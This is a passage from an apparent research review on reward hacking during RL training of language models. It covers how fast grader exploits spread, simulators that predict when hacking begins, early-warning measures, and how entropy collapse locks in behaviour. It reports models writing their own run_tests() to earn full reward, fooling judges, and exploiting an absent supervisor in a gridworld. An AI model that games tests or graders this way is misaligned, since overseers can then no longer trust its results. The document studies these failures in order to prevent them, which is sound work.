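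Twenty agents, trained independently with different random starting weights and random events in the game, all ended up using one of two strategies. Nine used a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and eleven used a backhand shot from the right. The company did not reveal which strategies its testers considered exploits, so the result shows that the agents converged on the same two ways of scoring, but not necessarily on exploits.

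Many other strategies existed despite this convergence. Fuchs and colleagues also trained agents one after another, and stopped rewarding each new agent for a shot if an earlier agent usually took the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. In each of two such sequences, the first ten attempts produced the two common strategies and eight others. Most strategies appeared in both sequences, but in a different order, and each sequence included at least one that the other did not. When the researchers first used this method, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

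The hockey agents started from random networks, so they shared no habits from pretraining, and their training algorithm encouraged exploration. They probably arrived at similar strategies because the rewards strongly favoured two of them, with chance deciding between the two. Language-model runs that start from the same policy share an initial mix of behaviours as well as a grader, which is another reason they might find the same exploit first.

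Fuchs and colleagues warn against using a second run to check whether an exploit has been fixed. The agent may not find the exploit again just because it settled on another strategy, so testers still have to try the original exploit themselves.

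## How soon an exploit takes over

Developers can usually tell from exposure which exploit will appear first, but they also need to know when it will take over. An exploit that takes over at step 20 can spoil most of a training run, while one that needs 2,000 steps may never matter.

### Starting frequency

Prime Intellect also measured the effect of starting frequency in its forest-story runs, each of which rewarded one hidden word. The table shows how long that word took to appear in half of the stories.

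| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarer words took longer, but the delay grew more slowly than the rarity. "Copper" was 25 times as rare as "forgotten" and took about four times as long. According to the equations for the time to reach 50%, it should take 2.3 times as long under the replicator rule, 5.7 times under normalized training with very large groups, and 20 times under the plain gradient. The observed increase lies between the first two predictions.

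The lowest frequencies are very uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/640, which suggests the company counted words in 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times, and the true frequency of "Tuesday" could be from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The words also differ in how well they fit a forest story, so frequency may not be the only reason "Tuesday" was slow.

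Prime Intellect concludes that above a frequency of about 1%, an exploit takes over three to five steps sooner with each doubling of its frequency, and that below 1%, frequency matters less. Five words are too few to establish this, and the times for the three rarest don't clearly level off. The model is also small, and each run lasted only 100 steps. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest, since it used the article to launch a programme of free experiments on its own training platform.

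In its other experiments, the company rewarded the word "silver" and tracked how much the hidden reward varied within each group of answers. This variance was near zero at first, climbed steeply over roughly 20 steps, and peaked within two steps of the point where "silver" reached half of the answers. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance p(1 − p) must peak when p is one half, so this mainly confirms that the formula describes the runs. The variance gives little early warning because the exploit is already common when it peaks.

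### Competition with the honest task

The "silver" experiments also varied the task that the model was supposed to do. It had to write a short text that met up to nine conditions, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The training reward was

reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

where the visible score measures how well the text meets the conditions, the hidden score is 1 if it contains "silver", and w is the hidden score's weight. The company changed only how it calculated the visible score.

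| Visible score | Course of the visible score | Steps until half of answers had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every condition is met | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest condition only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if any condition is met | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because it had already succeeded. Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited training signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain it more precisely.

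Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains "silver" and w is 0.1. If all eight have the same visible score, the answer with "silver" gets an advantage of +2.47, as it would at any other positive w. If the visible scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 and are unrelated to the word, the group's rewards are much more spread out, and the average advantage from including "silver" falls to about +0.6. A small flaw in the reward can therefore have a large effect once the answers no longer differ in anything else the grader rewards.

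An extra rule intended to block an exploit can speed it up for the same reason. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v" to block the word "silver", the word spread faster. The company attributes this to the rule limiting how far the visible score could rise, since many ordinary words also contain a "v".

A policy that has lost its honest solutions to a problem might therefore exploit the grader sooner, even if the exploit is no more common. If the pass rate falls from 21% to 5% because honest solutions have disappeared, the advantage of a rare exploit that always passes rises from 1.9 to 4.4 under the formula for large groups. Preference tuning can also lower this advantage. In the earlier example with two exploits, it raised the pass rate from 21% to 65%, which would reduce the advantage from 1.9 to 0.7.

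*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) directly varied the mixture of honest and exploitative answers. The researchers trained a very small neural network to choose among fixed answers, some correct, some wrong but accepted, and some rejected. The grader always accepted two thirds of the starting policy's answers, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong was 10%, 30% or 50%.

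Averaged over ten repetitions, accuracy rose throughout training when the wrong share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%. The grader and the overall pass rate were the same in all three cases, so the starting mixture determined when reward and accuracy began to diverge.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the share of wrong answers. Each update favours accepted wrong answers in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so they gain faster as they become more common. Updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones can also make wrong answers more or less common, depending on which parameters the correct and wrong answers share.

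They then applied GRPO to a language model with half a billion parameters, starting from two fine-tuning mixtures. In both cases, accuracy fell from about 30% to 2% or less within 20 rounds. They note that the mixtures also changed how the model responds to updates, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of starting frequency.

### The same exploit under different training recipes

Deng and colleagues studied timing on a larger scale, with 325 RL runs on programming problems. In most of the runs, the exploitable flaw was in how the grader tested programs. The prompt mentioned a run_tests() function but did not show it, so the model could write its own version and earn full reward by passing it. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

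A higher starting rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset. Even with the same starting policy, onset changed with the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the prompts. Deng and colleagues call the combination of starting policy, prompts and settings a recipe. They built a simulator, SimHack, to predict onset for a new recipe without running it.

For each prompt, SimHack stores the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else, without simulating the language model itself. The researchers estimate the initial probabilities by sampling the starting policy. At each simulated step, SimHack draws answers for the scheduled prompts and rewards them relative to their group, as GRPO does. It then updates the probabilities for all prompts, including those not scheduled, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacks more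 likely on others. The researchers fit the strength of these influences to real runs.

After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Each prediction was the median of 100 simulated runs. Compared with the medians from real runs, the predictions had an average error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, so onset varies considerably by chance even when the recipe stays the same.

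The average error may slightly understate how inaccurate the predictions are. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset if a run never reaches 50%, so the error may be zero only because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached 50%. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. The simulator also needs real runs on problems from the same pool, so it can't predict onset in an entirely new environment.

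Sampling more answers per prompt is expected to bring onset forward, but theories differ on how much. Going from 16 to 64 answers per prompt quadruples the number of rewards a rare exploit earns in each step. If onset requires a fixed number of rewards, it should come in a quarter as many steps. But GRPO averages over answers, and according to the formula for small groups, the average push on a rare exploit only doubles. Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per step in all their runs, so their results can't show which theory is right.

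Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other prompt orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. This explanation fits the "silver" experiments and the finding that judge exploits rose sharply only on hard problems.

The researchers also designed new prompt orders and used SimHack to choose four. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. The prompts and the starting policy were the same, so a developer can nearly double the time before onset without changing the policy's diversity.

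### Why exposure predicted timing for the judges

In the experiments with language-model judges, onset was roughly proportional to 1/exposure. This seems to conflict with the finding that the starting rate of hacking does not determine onset. The results are compatible if we write

onset step ≈ K / exposure

where K is the number of rewards an exploit must earn, counted at its starting rate. Lyu and colleagues kept the training recipe almost constant, so K should have changed relatively little while exposure changed a lot. Deng and colleagues changed the recipe, and with it K. A lower learning rate, for instance, makes each reward count for less, so the exploit must earn more of them.

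Even when the recipe stayed the same, the number of rewards before onset varied more than threefold. Lyu and colleagues separately built a judge that accepted any answer without a box around it. The policy began to exploit this judge at step 150, after about 300 rewards, a count within the range of the main runs. Exposure therefore roughly predicts timing for a known recipe, but a developer would need to re-estimate K after changing the recipe.

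The studies also differ in what they count as hacking. Lyu and colleagues counted only wrong answers that fooled the judge. Deng and colleagues also counted failed attempts to rig the test and correct solutions that came with a rigged test. Failed attempts earn no reward for passing, so a policy can start with a high hacking rate but low exposure.

The studies also define onset differently. Lyu and colleagues put it at a rise of 5 percentage points, while Deng and colleagues used a threshold of 50%. How much this matters depends on how the exploit grows. Under the plain gradient, an exploit that starts at 1% takes 80% of the time it needs to reach 50% just to reach 6%, so the choice of threshold makes little difference. Under the replicator rule, that share is only 40%, so the choice matters more.

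Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds for dating the onset of hacking. Each required both a gap between the biased and unbiased scores and a high share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. When the judge favoured self-praise in an instruction-following task, all 12 put onset between steps 478 and 492. When it favoured a particular format, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443. The model produced that format only 66% of the time even when told to, so the exploit spread slowly and reached the different thresholds many steps apart.

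An average exploit rate also hides differences between prompts. Suppose one policy uses an exploit 1% of the time on every prompt, while another uses it 50% of the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Both average 1%. With 16 answers per prompt, the exploit appears in about 15% of the first policy's groups and about 2% of the second's. If nothing else passes, the first policy gets a useful signal on many more prompts. The second policy's exploit can become common on all prompts only if training on a few prompts changes behaviour on the others, which is why SimHack tracks each prompt separately.

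### Measuring an exploit before it appears

To predict timing from exposure, a developer has to estimate propensity, but they might need to sample millions of answers to see a one-in-a-million exploit even once. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples.

EleutherAI first tried to study reward hacking in RL itself. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly during RL unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

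EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. When told to look for exploits, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. The group suspects that Qwen learned slowly in RL because it rarely used exploits without being told to look for them.

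In a later study, EleutherAI used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce exploits and collected the reasoning it wrote beforehand. They gave the opening of that reasoning to the original model and let it continue. Each resulting exploit then counted in proportion to

(probability of the opening under the original model) / (probability of the opening under the copy)

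Suppose an opening has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the copy. An exploit that follows it then counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit. With enough samples, the average of these weights approaches the true probability of an exploit under the original model.

The researchers checked the method by applying it to GPT-OSS at several points during fine-tuning on exploits and comparing its estimates with rates from direct sampling.

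| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At checkpoints 1 and 15, the estimates were too low by a factor of about 100,000. Later they were too high and even exceeded 100%, which can happen when a few samples carry very large weights. The early estimates were too low because the copy's openings were about exploiting the grader, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". An estimate near zero is therefore not evidence that a run is safe.

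The trend in the estimate was more useful than its level. When exploit types were ranked by their trend over the first three checkpoints, every type that later exceeded 10% placed higher than every type that didn't. Measuring the probability of example exploits directly did no better than chance. The test was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges, because eight of the ten cases that stayed below 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits. The models also learned through fine-tuning, not RL, and a trend can be measured only after training has begun.

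Beigi, Jin and Huang (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 2026) looked for an earlier sign in the model's understanding of exploits. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a test program that had three known flaws. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Their score is the share of exploits for which other language models rated all three answers highly.

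The score reached 35% at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began about 40 steps later, at about step 164. The score also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where under 5% of answers were hacks, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. The 40-step lead is less certain, since the researchers chose the 35% threshold only to describe their results. They also tested only exploits they already knew about.

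In another test, Beigi and colleagues took a model that had already learned to hack and trained it for 80 steps with a reliable grader. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, but its score barely changed. When they brought back the flawed grader, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They attribute this to the understanding that the model had kept, but it could also be because hacking was more frequent at the start. Under the plain gradient, hacking would take over about 7.5 times as fast from 3% of answers as from 0.4%. The starting frequency could therefore explain the difference if the original model hacked in about 0.4% of its answers.

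### Diversity with propensity held constant

To test whether general diversity affects how soon an exploit takes over, researchers would have to vary diversity while keeping the exploit's starting probability the same. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The closest study, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), compares narrow and diverse fine-tuning before RL for command-line agents and reports that diverse fine-tuning can reduce reward hacking. We would expect the opposite if general diversity simply helped a policy find exploits. But diverse examples can also teach the model more honest solutions and change how often it produces each exploit. Either effect could explain the benefit, and both would be consistent with the theory.

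Other researchers have changed diversity during RL. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent should complete laps of a track but can earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single tile. A small entropy bonus left the exploits unchanged, and a bonus ten times larger made the outputs incoherent. In another puzzle, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.

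That prompt affects the policy from the first step, so it resembles a change in starting diversity. But it also tells the model to question the obvious move, which in this puzzle is the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao therefore can't separate the effect of more varied behaviour from the effect of a lower propensity to exploit.

A proper test could start with several copies of one model, fine-tuned to differ in how varied their wording or methods are. Before RL, researchers would sample each copy to confirm that the exploit and the honest solutions were equally common, both overall and on individual prompts. If the theory is right, the copies should reach onset at about the same time. The test would need many runs, because in the experiments of Deng and colleagues, even the median of five runs was off by nearly a quarter on average.

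## How entropy collapse during RL locks in what was found first

RL itself reduces the variety of a policy's outputs, so any variety that survives preference tuning may not last long. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, its entropy fell from about 0.25 to almost zero, with a sharp drop in the first 50 steps. Researchers call this entropy collapse. After the collapse, it may be much harder to find an exploit that the policy has not yet sampled or to remove one that has already taken over.

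### When a reward raises or lowers entropy

The entropy of a policy over its outputs is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a). Suppose the probability of output a grows at a relative rate g(a). Because the probabilities always add up to 1, differentiating gives

dH/dt = −Σ π(a) g(a) log π(a) = −Cov(log π, g)

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) includes a short proof. Under the replicator rule, g(a) is the output's reward minus the average reward. Subtracting an average does not affect a covariance, so

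dH/dt = −Cov(log π, r)

Entropy therefore falls when likely outputs receive more reward than unlikely ones, and rises in the opposite case. Suppose a policy produces one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If only the common output receives a reward of 1, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.198, and entropy falls at that rate. If only the rare output receives the reward, entropy rises at the same rate. Average reward improves equally fast in both cases because the reward variance is 0.09 in each.

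Penalties have the opposite effect to rewards. Penalizing a likely output raises entropy, and penalizing an unlikely one lowers it. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, trained one policy only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect answers. Entropy collapsed quickly in the first and stayed high in the second.

In ordinary training, the covariance is usually positive because models tend to give good answers a higher probability to begin with. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy loses entropy even if every update uses fresh samples. Reusing a batch for several updates makes entropy fall further.

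For policy gradients, the best-known version of the rule comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. With a separate logit for each output, a small step of the plain gradient changes entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage, as *LightReasoner* (2025) restates it. The extra π reduces the influence of rare outputs, just as it slows their growth.

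Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy exactly. But Hao and colleagues found correlations of only 0 to 0.05 between that estimate and the real change in GRPO runs with three models. They attribute the mismatch to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which works token by token and accounts for clipping, had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the real change. Both groups agree on which kinds of update raise entropy and which lower it, so they mainly disagree about how accurately the formula predicts a real training step.

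### Does better performance cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy and performance:

R = −a × e^H + b

R is the score on a validation set, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. If a is 0.3, for example, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0 corresponds to a 0.19 increase in R. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the predicted ceiling for R is b − a.

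According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the experiments covered 11 models. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

The curve follows one model through training, so it can't show whether a preference-tuned model has less to gain than the more varied model it was tuned from. It also doesn't cover training on a flawed grader. A policy trained that way can lose entropy by learning an exploit, and we then have no reason to expect its true performance to improve.

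Later experiments suggest that the trade-off does not always hold. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* kept entropy near its starting value with a bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below that value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition still rose and ended higher than in a run whose entropy collapsed. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to +0.63 on instruction following.

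Low entropy doesn't necessarily stop learning. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), the entropy of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in 120 steps, but accuracy peaked after that in both runs. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues note that some researchers have improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy.

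Petrenko and colleagues offer a partial reconciliation. In their runs, test accuracy correlated with a policy's total entropy over training, and entropy differences confined to the last few steps hardly mattered. This fits the idea that variety is most useful before the policy settles into particular behaviours.

### How an exploit changes entropy as it spreads

Suppose an exploit with probability p is the only behaviour that earns a reward, and let H_other be the entropy among the remaining behaviours. Under the replicator rule,

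dH/dt = p(1 − p) × [ln((1 − p)/p) − H_other]

Entropy rises until p reaches 1/(1 + e^H_other) and falls after that. The table compares a policy with one other behaviour to a policy with ten equally common other behaviours.

| Exploit's share | Entropy, one other behaviour | Entropy, ten other behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
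| 99% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With one alternative, entropy rises about twelvefold before it collapses. With ten alternatives, it rises by less than 3% and starts to fall once the exploit reaches 9%. A developer watching the entropy of a varied policy would therefore hardly notice the initial rise.

The signal is probably even weaker in practice, because training software usually logs the average entropy over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether the model cheats. A rare honest solution would produce the same curve as it spread, so we can't tell from a rise and fall in entropy which kind of behaviour the policy has learned.

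### Why the first behaviour is hard to displace

Suppose a policy solves a task honestly 20% of the time, uses an exploit 0.1% of the time and otherwise fails. The grader always accepts both the honest solutions and the exploit. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the replicator rule has raised the exploit's share to 0.5%. With one logit per behaviour, the plain softmax gradient has lowered it to 0.025%, because this gradient raises the logit of the more common rewarded behaviour faster.

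If the exploit makes up 0.025% of answers, a run with 256 answers per step would sample it about once every 16 steps. Each appearance would also reinforce it only weakly, because a passing answer has an advantage of about 0.1 when 99% of answers pass, compared with 2.0 when 20% pass. An early collapse onto honest answers can therefore keep an exploit from spreading, even though the grader would accept it.

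This protection holds only if the exploit earns no more than an honest solution. If honest solutions earn 0.8 and the exploit earns 1, a single exploit in a group with seven honest answers gets an advantage of +2.47, and it would get the same advantage if the gap in reward were smaller. The policy must also be able to solve the problems, which fits the finding that the judge exploits increased rapidly only on hard problems.

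Entropy collapse on one set of problems may affect others. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that training on mathematics also reduced entropy on prompts from other fields, though to a lesser extent. An exploit could therefore become rarer on hard problems while the policy is learning to solve easy ones, but the paper did not measure exploits.

After the policy collapses onto an exploit, nearly every group contains only passing answers for as long as the flaw remains, so the reward does not push the policy back toward honest solutions. Once the developer fixes the grader, honest solutions have to grow from whatever share of the output they still hold. With groups of eight, they take about nine times as long to recover from 0.1% as from 1%.

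Recovery can still be fast if enough honest behaviour remains. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, 80 steps with a reliable grader reduced hacking to 3%. Recovery probably depends more on how far the policy collapsed before the repair than on its having learned an exploit.

Lock-in can be stronger when the reward depends on what the policy usually does. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses training that rewards answers for agreeing with the policy's other answers, without checking whether they are right. For a range of entropy bonuses, both an evenly spread policy and a collapsed one are stable. A bonus in that range can keep a spread-out policy from collapsing but can't restore diversity to one that has already collapsed. A fixed grader does not create this form of lock-in, but an automated judge might if a developer keeps retraining it on the policy's answers.

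### Ways to keep entropy up

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes several attempts to prevent entropy collapse in a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. With no entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The agent's answers to the same question became similar and earned similar rewards, so learning stalled. A small entropy bonus did not stop the fall, and a larger one made the outputs incoherent.

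Verma then used Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit, usually from 20% to 28%, and leaves the lower limit unchanged. This lets a token with a probability of 1% reach 1.28% instead of 1.2% before clipping takes effect. Hao and colleagues found that the upper limit mostly affects unlikely tokens in correct answers, and reinforcing those tokens raises entropy.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Clip-Higher prevented collapse and increased entropy, while loosening the lower limit to 28% made collapse worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that loosening the upper and lower limits has these opposite effects even when rewards are random. But in Verma's agent, Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse.

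Numerical rounding can undo the benefit. Petrenko and colleagues show that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which on average inflates the measured ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Increases in probability then hit the upper limit too early and decreases hit the lower limit too late, which has the same effect as loosening the lower limit instead of the upper one. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes the bias.

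Cui and colleagues act directly on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a small fraction of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. *Recipe* (2025), their guide for users of the verl training library, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
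| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high.

Clip-Cov also gave Verma's agent its most stable run. Entropy swung by smaller and smaller amounts, seemed to settle at about 0.73 and then drifted down towards 0.64. This run also kept the raised upper clipping limit, so comparing it with the first run can't isolate Clip-Cov's effect. In Verma's later work on a 14-billion-parameter coding agent, entropy first fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, leaving answers only about four tokens long. A later version with stronger controls stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn to solve the tasks, which shows that stability alone is not enough.

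Clip-Cov can also fail outright. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a Clip-Cov run with a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses had grown to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer had dropped from 95.2% to 1%. Most updates in that period had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

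Other methods adjust the balance between updates that raise entropy and those that lower it. Xu and colleagues estimate the total effect of each kind in a batch, then multiply the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, where

λ = (total decrease − total increase) / (total decrease + total increase)

If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. *ReCo* (2026) reweights GRPO differently. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an entropy of 0.164, compared with 0.041 under GRPO.

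Petrenko and colleagues use automatic controllers to steer entropy towards a target. Their methods include REPO, which modifies the advantages, and ADAPO, which adjusts the clipping limits. Policies trained this way were better at learning a second environment after the first. This is relevant to lock-in because a policy must also learn something new when a developer repairs a flawed grader.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, seems to be less useful. *SCOPE-RL* found that it did not prevent collapse under GRPO. On two puzzle games, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that the extra entropy did not widen the range of solutions as a more targeted method did. Useful variety also doesn't require high token entropy. In *RC-GRPO* (2026), which conditions a model's answers on a reward level, groups of answers remained varied and reward improved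 while entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037.

### Does higher entropy raise or lower exploitation?

An entropy bonus can make an exploit more or less likely, depending on how common the exploit is and how much reward it gets. Suppose the grader is fixed, the policy has a separate logit for each output, and training maximizes the average reward plus c times the entropy. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to exp(reward/c), which doesn't depend on the starting policy. With a KL penalty, the best policy does depend on the starting policy, because it preserves the starting ratio between equally rewarded outputs.

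In the example with 20% honest solutions and 0.1% exploits, both behaviours earn a reward of 1. If we treat each as a single output, the entropy bonus would eventually make them equally common. More entropy would therefore greatly increase exploitation here, because the exploit would lose the protection of starting out 200 times rarer.

With the earlier grader, which gives honest solutions 0.8, the exploit 1 and failures 0, the exploit eventually takes over if c = 0. With c = 0.1, honest solutions keep a 12% share, and with c = 0.5 they keep 37%, though failures then make up 7%. More entropy reduces exploitation here but can't eliminate it. These shares are the end points of idealized training, and a real run would usually stop well before reaching them.

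Higher entropy could also help when the intended behaviour is rare. Çağatan and Zhao test this situation in gridworld experiments. In one puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the agent is supposed to avoid the shortcut either way. Before RL, their models scored poorly on both the visible reward and a hidden score for intended behaviour, with little gap between the two.

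RL created the gap between visible reward and hidden score. In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. In the racetrack puzzle, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth, but their hidden scores ended near zero, out of a possible 50 or so. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once and never sampled a full lap. Neither giving credit for individual steps nor showing the model more of its own history helped.

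Çağatan and Zhao tried entropy bonuses of 0.01 and 0.1, and neither solved the problem. They attribute this to the bonus varying individual tokens, whereas finding a safer strategy requires following a different route for many moves. This is plausible, but they give no entropy measurements for these runs, and the smaller bonus may not have raised entropy much. The failure of this remedy therefore doesn't show that entropy has no effect on exploitation.

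*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) offers weak evidence in the other direction. During GRPO training, accuracy on the evaluation set fell from about 75% to 58.4% while training accuracy stayed high, which the paper calls reward hacking. Its regularization method narrowed the gap, but the method does more than raise entropy, so the improvement may not come from higher entropy. The drop in evaluation accuracy may also partly reflect a difference in how the model generated answers in training and evaluation.

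A model can exploit a reward based on its own entropy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), one reward was computed from the model's token entropy instead of from tests. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% around step 30 and fell to 13.9% by step 160, while answers grew to about 8,100 tokens and entropy over whole answers approached zero. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

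The more targeted methods don't distinguish honest behaviour from exploits either. Clip-Higher lets the probability of unlikely tokens in rewarded answers rise further in each update. An exploit's distinctive tokens are often unlikely when it first appears, so Clip-Higher could bring on a rare exploit sooner. Clip-Cov mainly restrains tokens that are already likely and well rewarded, so it should slow whichever behaviour is becoming dominant. If that behaviour is an exploit, Clip-Cov could give the developer more time to fix the grader while some honest solutions remain.

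## Whether RL can find exploits the starting policy almost never produces

Preference tuning can make an exploit so rare that hundreds of thousands of sampled answers would not contain it. How long this protects a training run depends on whether RL can produce behaviour that the starting policy practically lacks. Researchers disagree about whether it can, and they have mostly studied correct solutions to hard problems rather than exploits. Their evidence applies to exploits to some extent, because RL reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

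### The case that RL only reweights

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the pass@k of models before and after RL. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version.

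More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They conclude that RL makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely but doesn't add new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked which questions models could solve before and after RL, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. One 1.5-billion-parameter model could still solve 2,388 of the questions its starting model had solved, but it lost 175 and gained only 48. Losses exceeded gains in all eight model comparisons, though often by a smaller margin. When they trained one model on the same mathematics data in two ways, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage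 on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduced it on four.

Token entropy does not always reveal this narrowing. In another version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during RL, while the entropy of the final answers, measured over 32 attempts per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO showed the same pattern. In three other models, both kinds of entropy fell.

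Wu and colleagues prove that idealized RL with a KL penalty raises the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so reweighting alone would not shrink coverage. The losses must come from something the idealization leaves out. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) identifies interference between problems as a likely cause. Learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely, and training favoured problems the model could already solve often. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell below the base model's. An exploit that works on only a few prompts could disappear in the same way.

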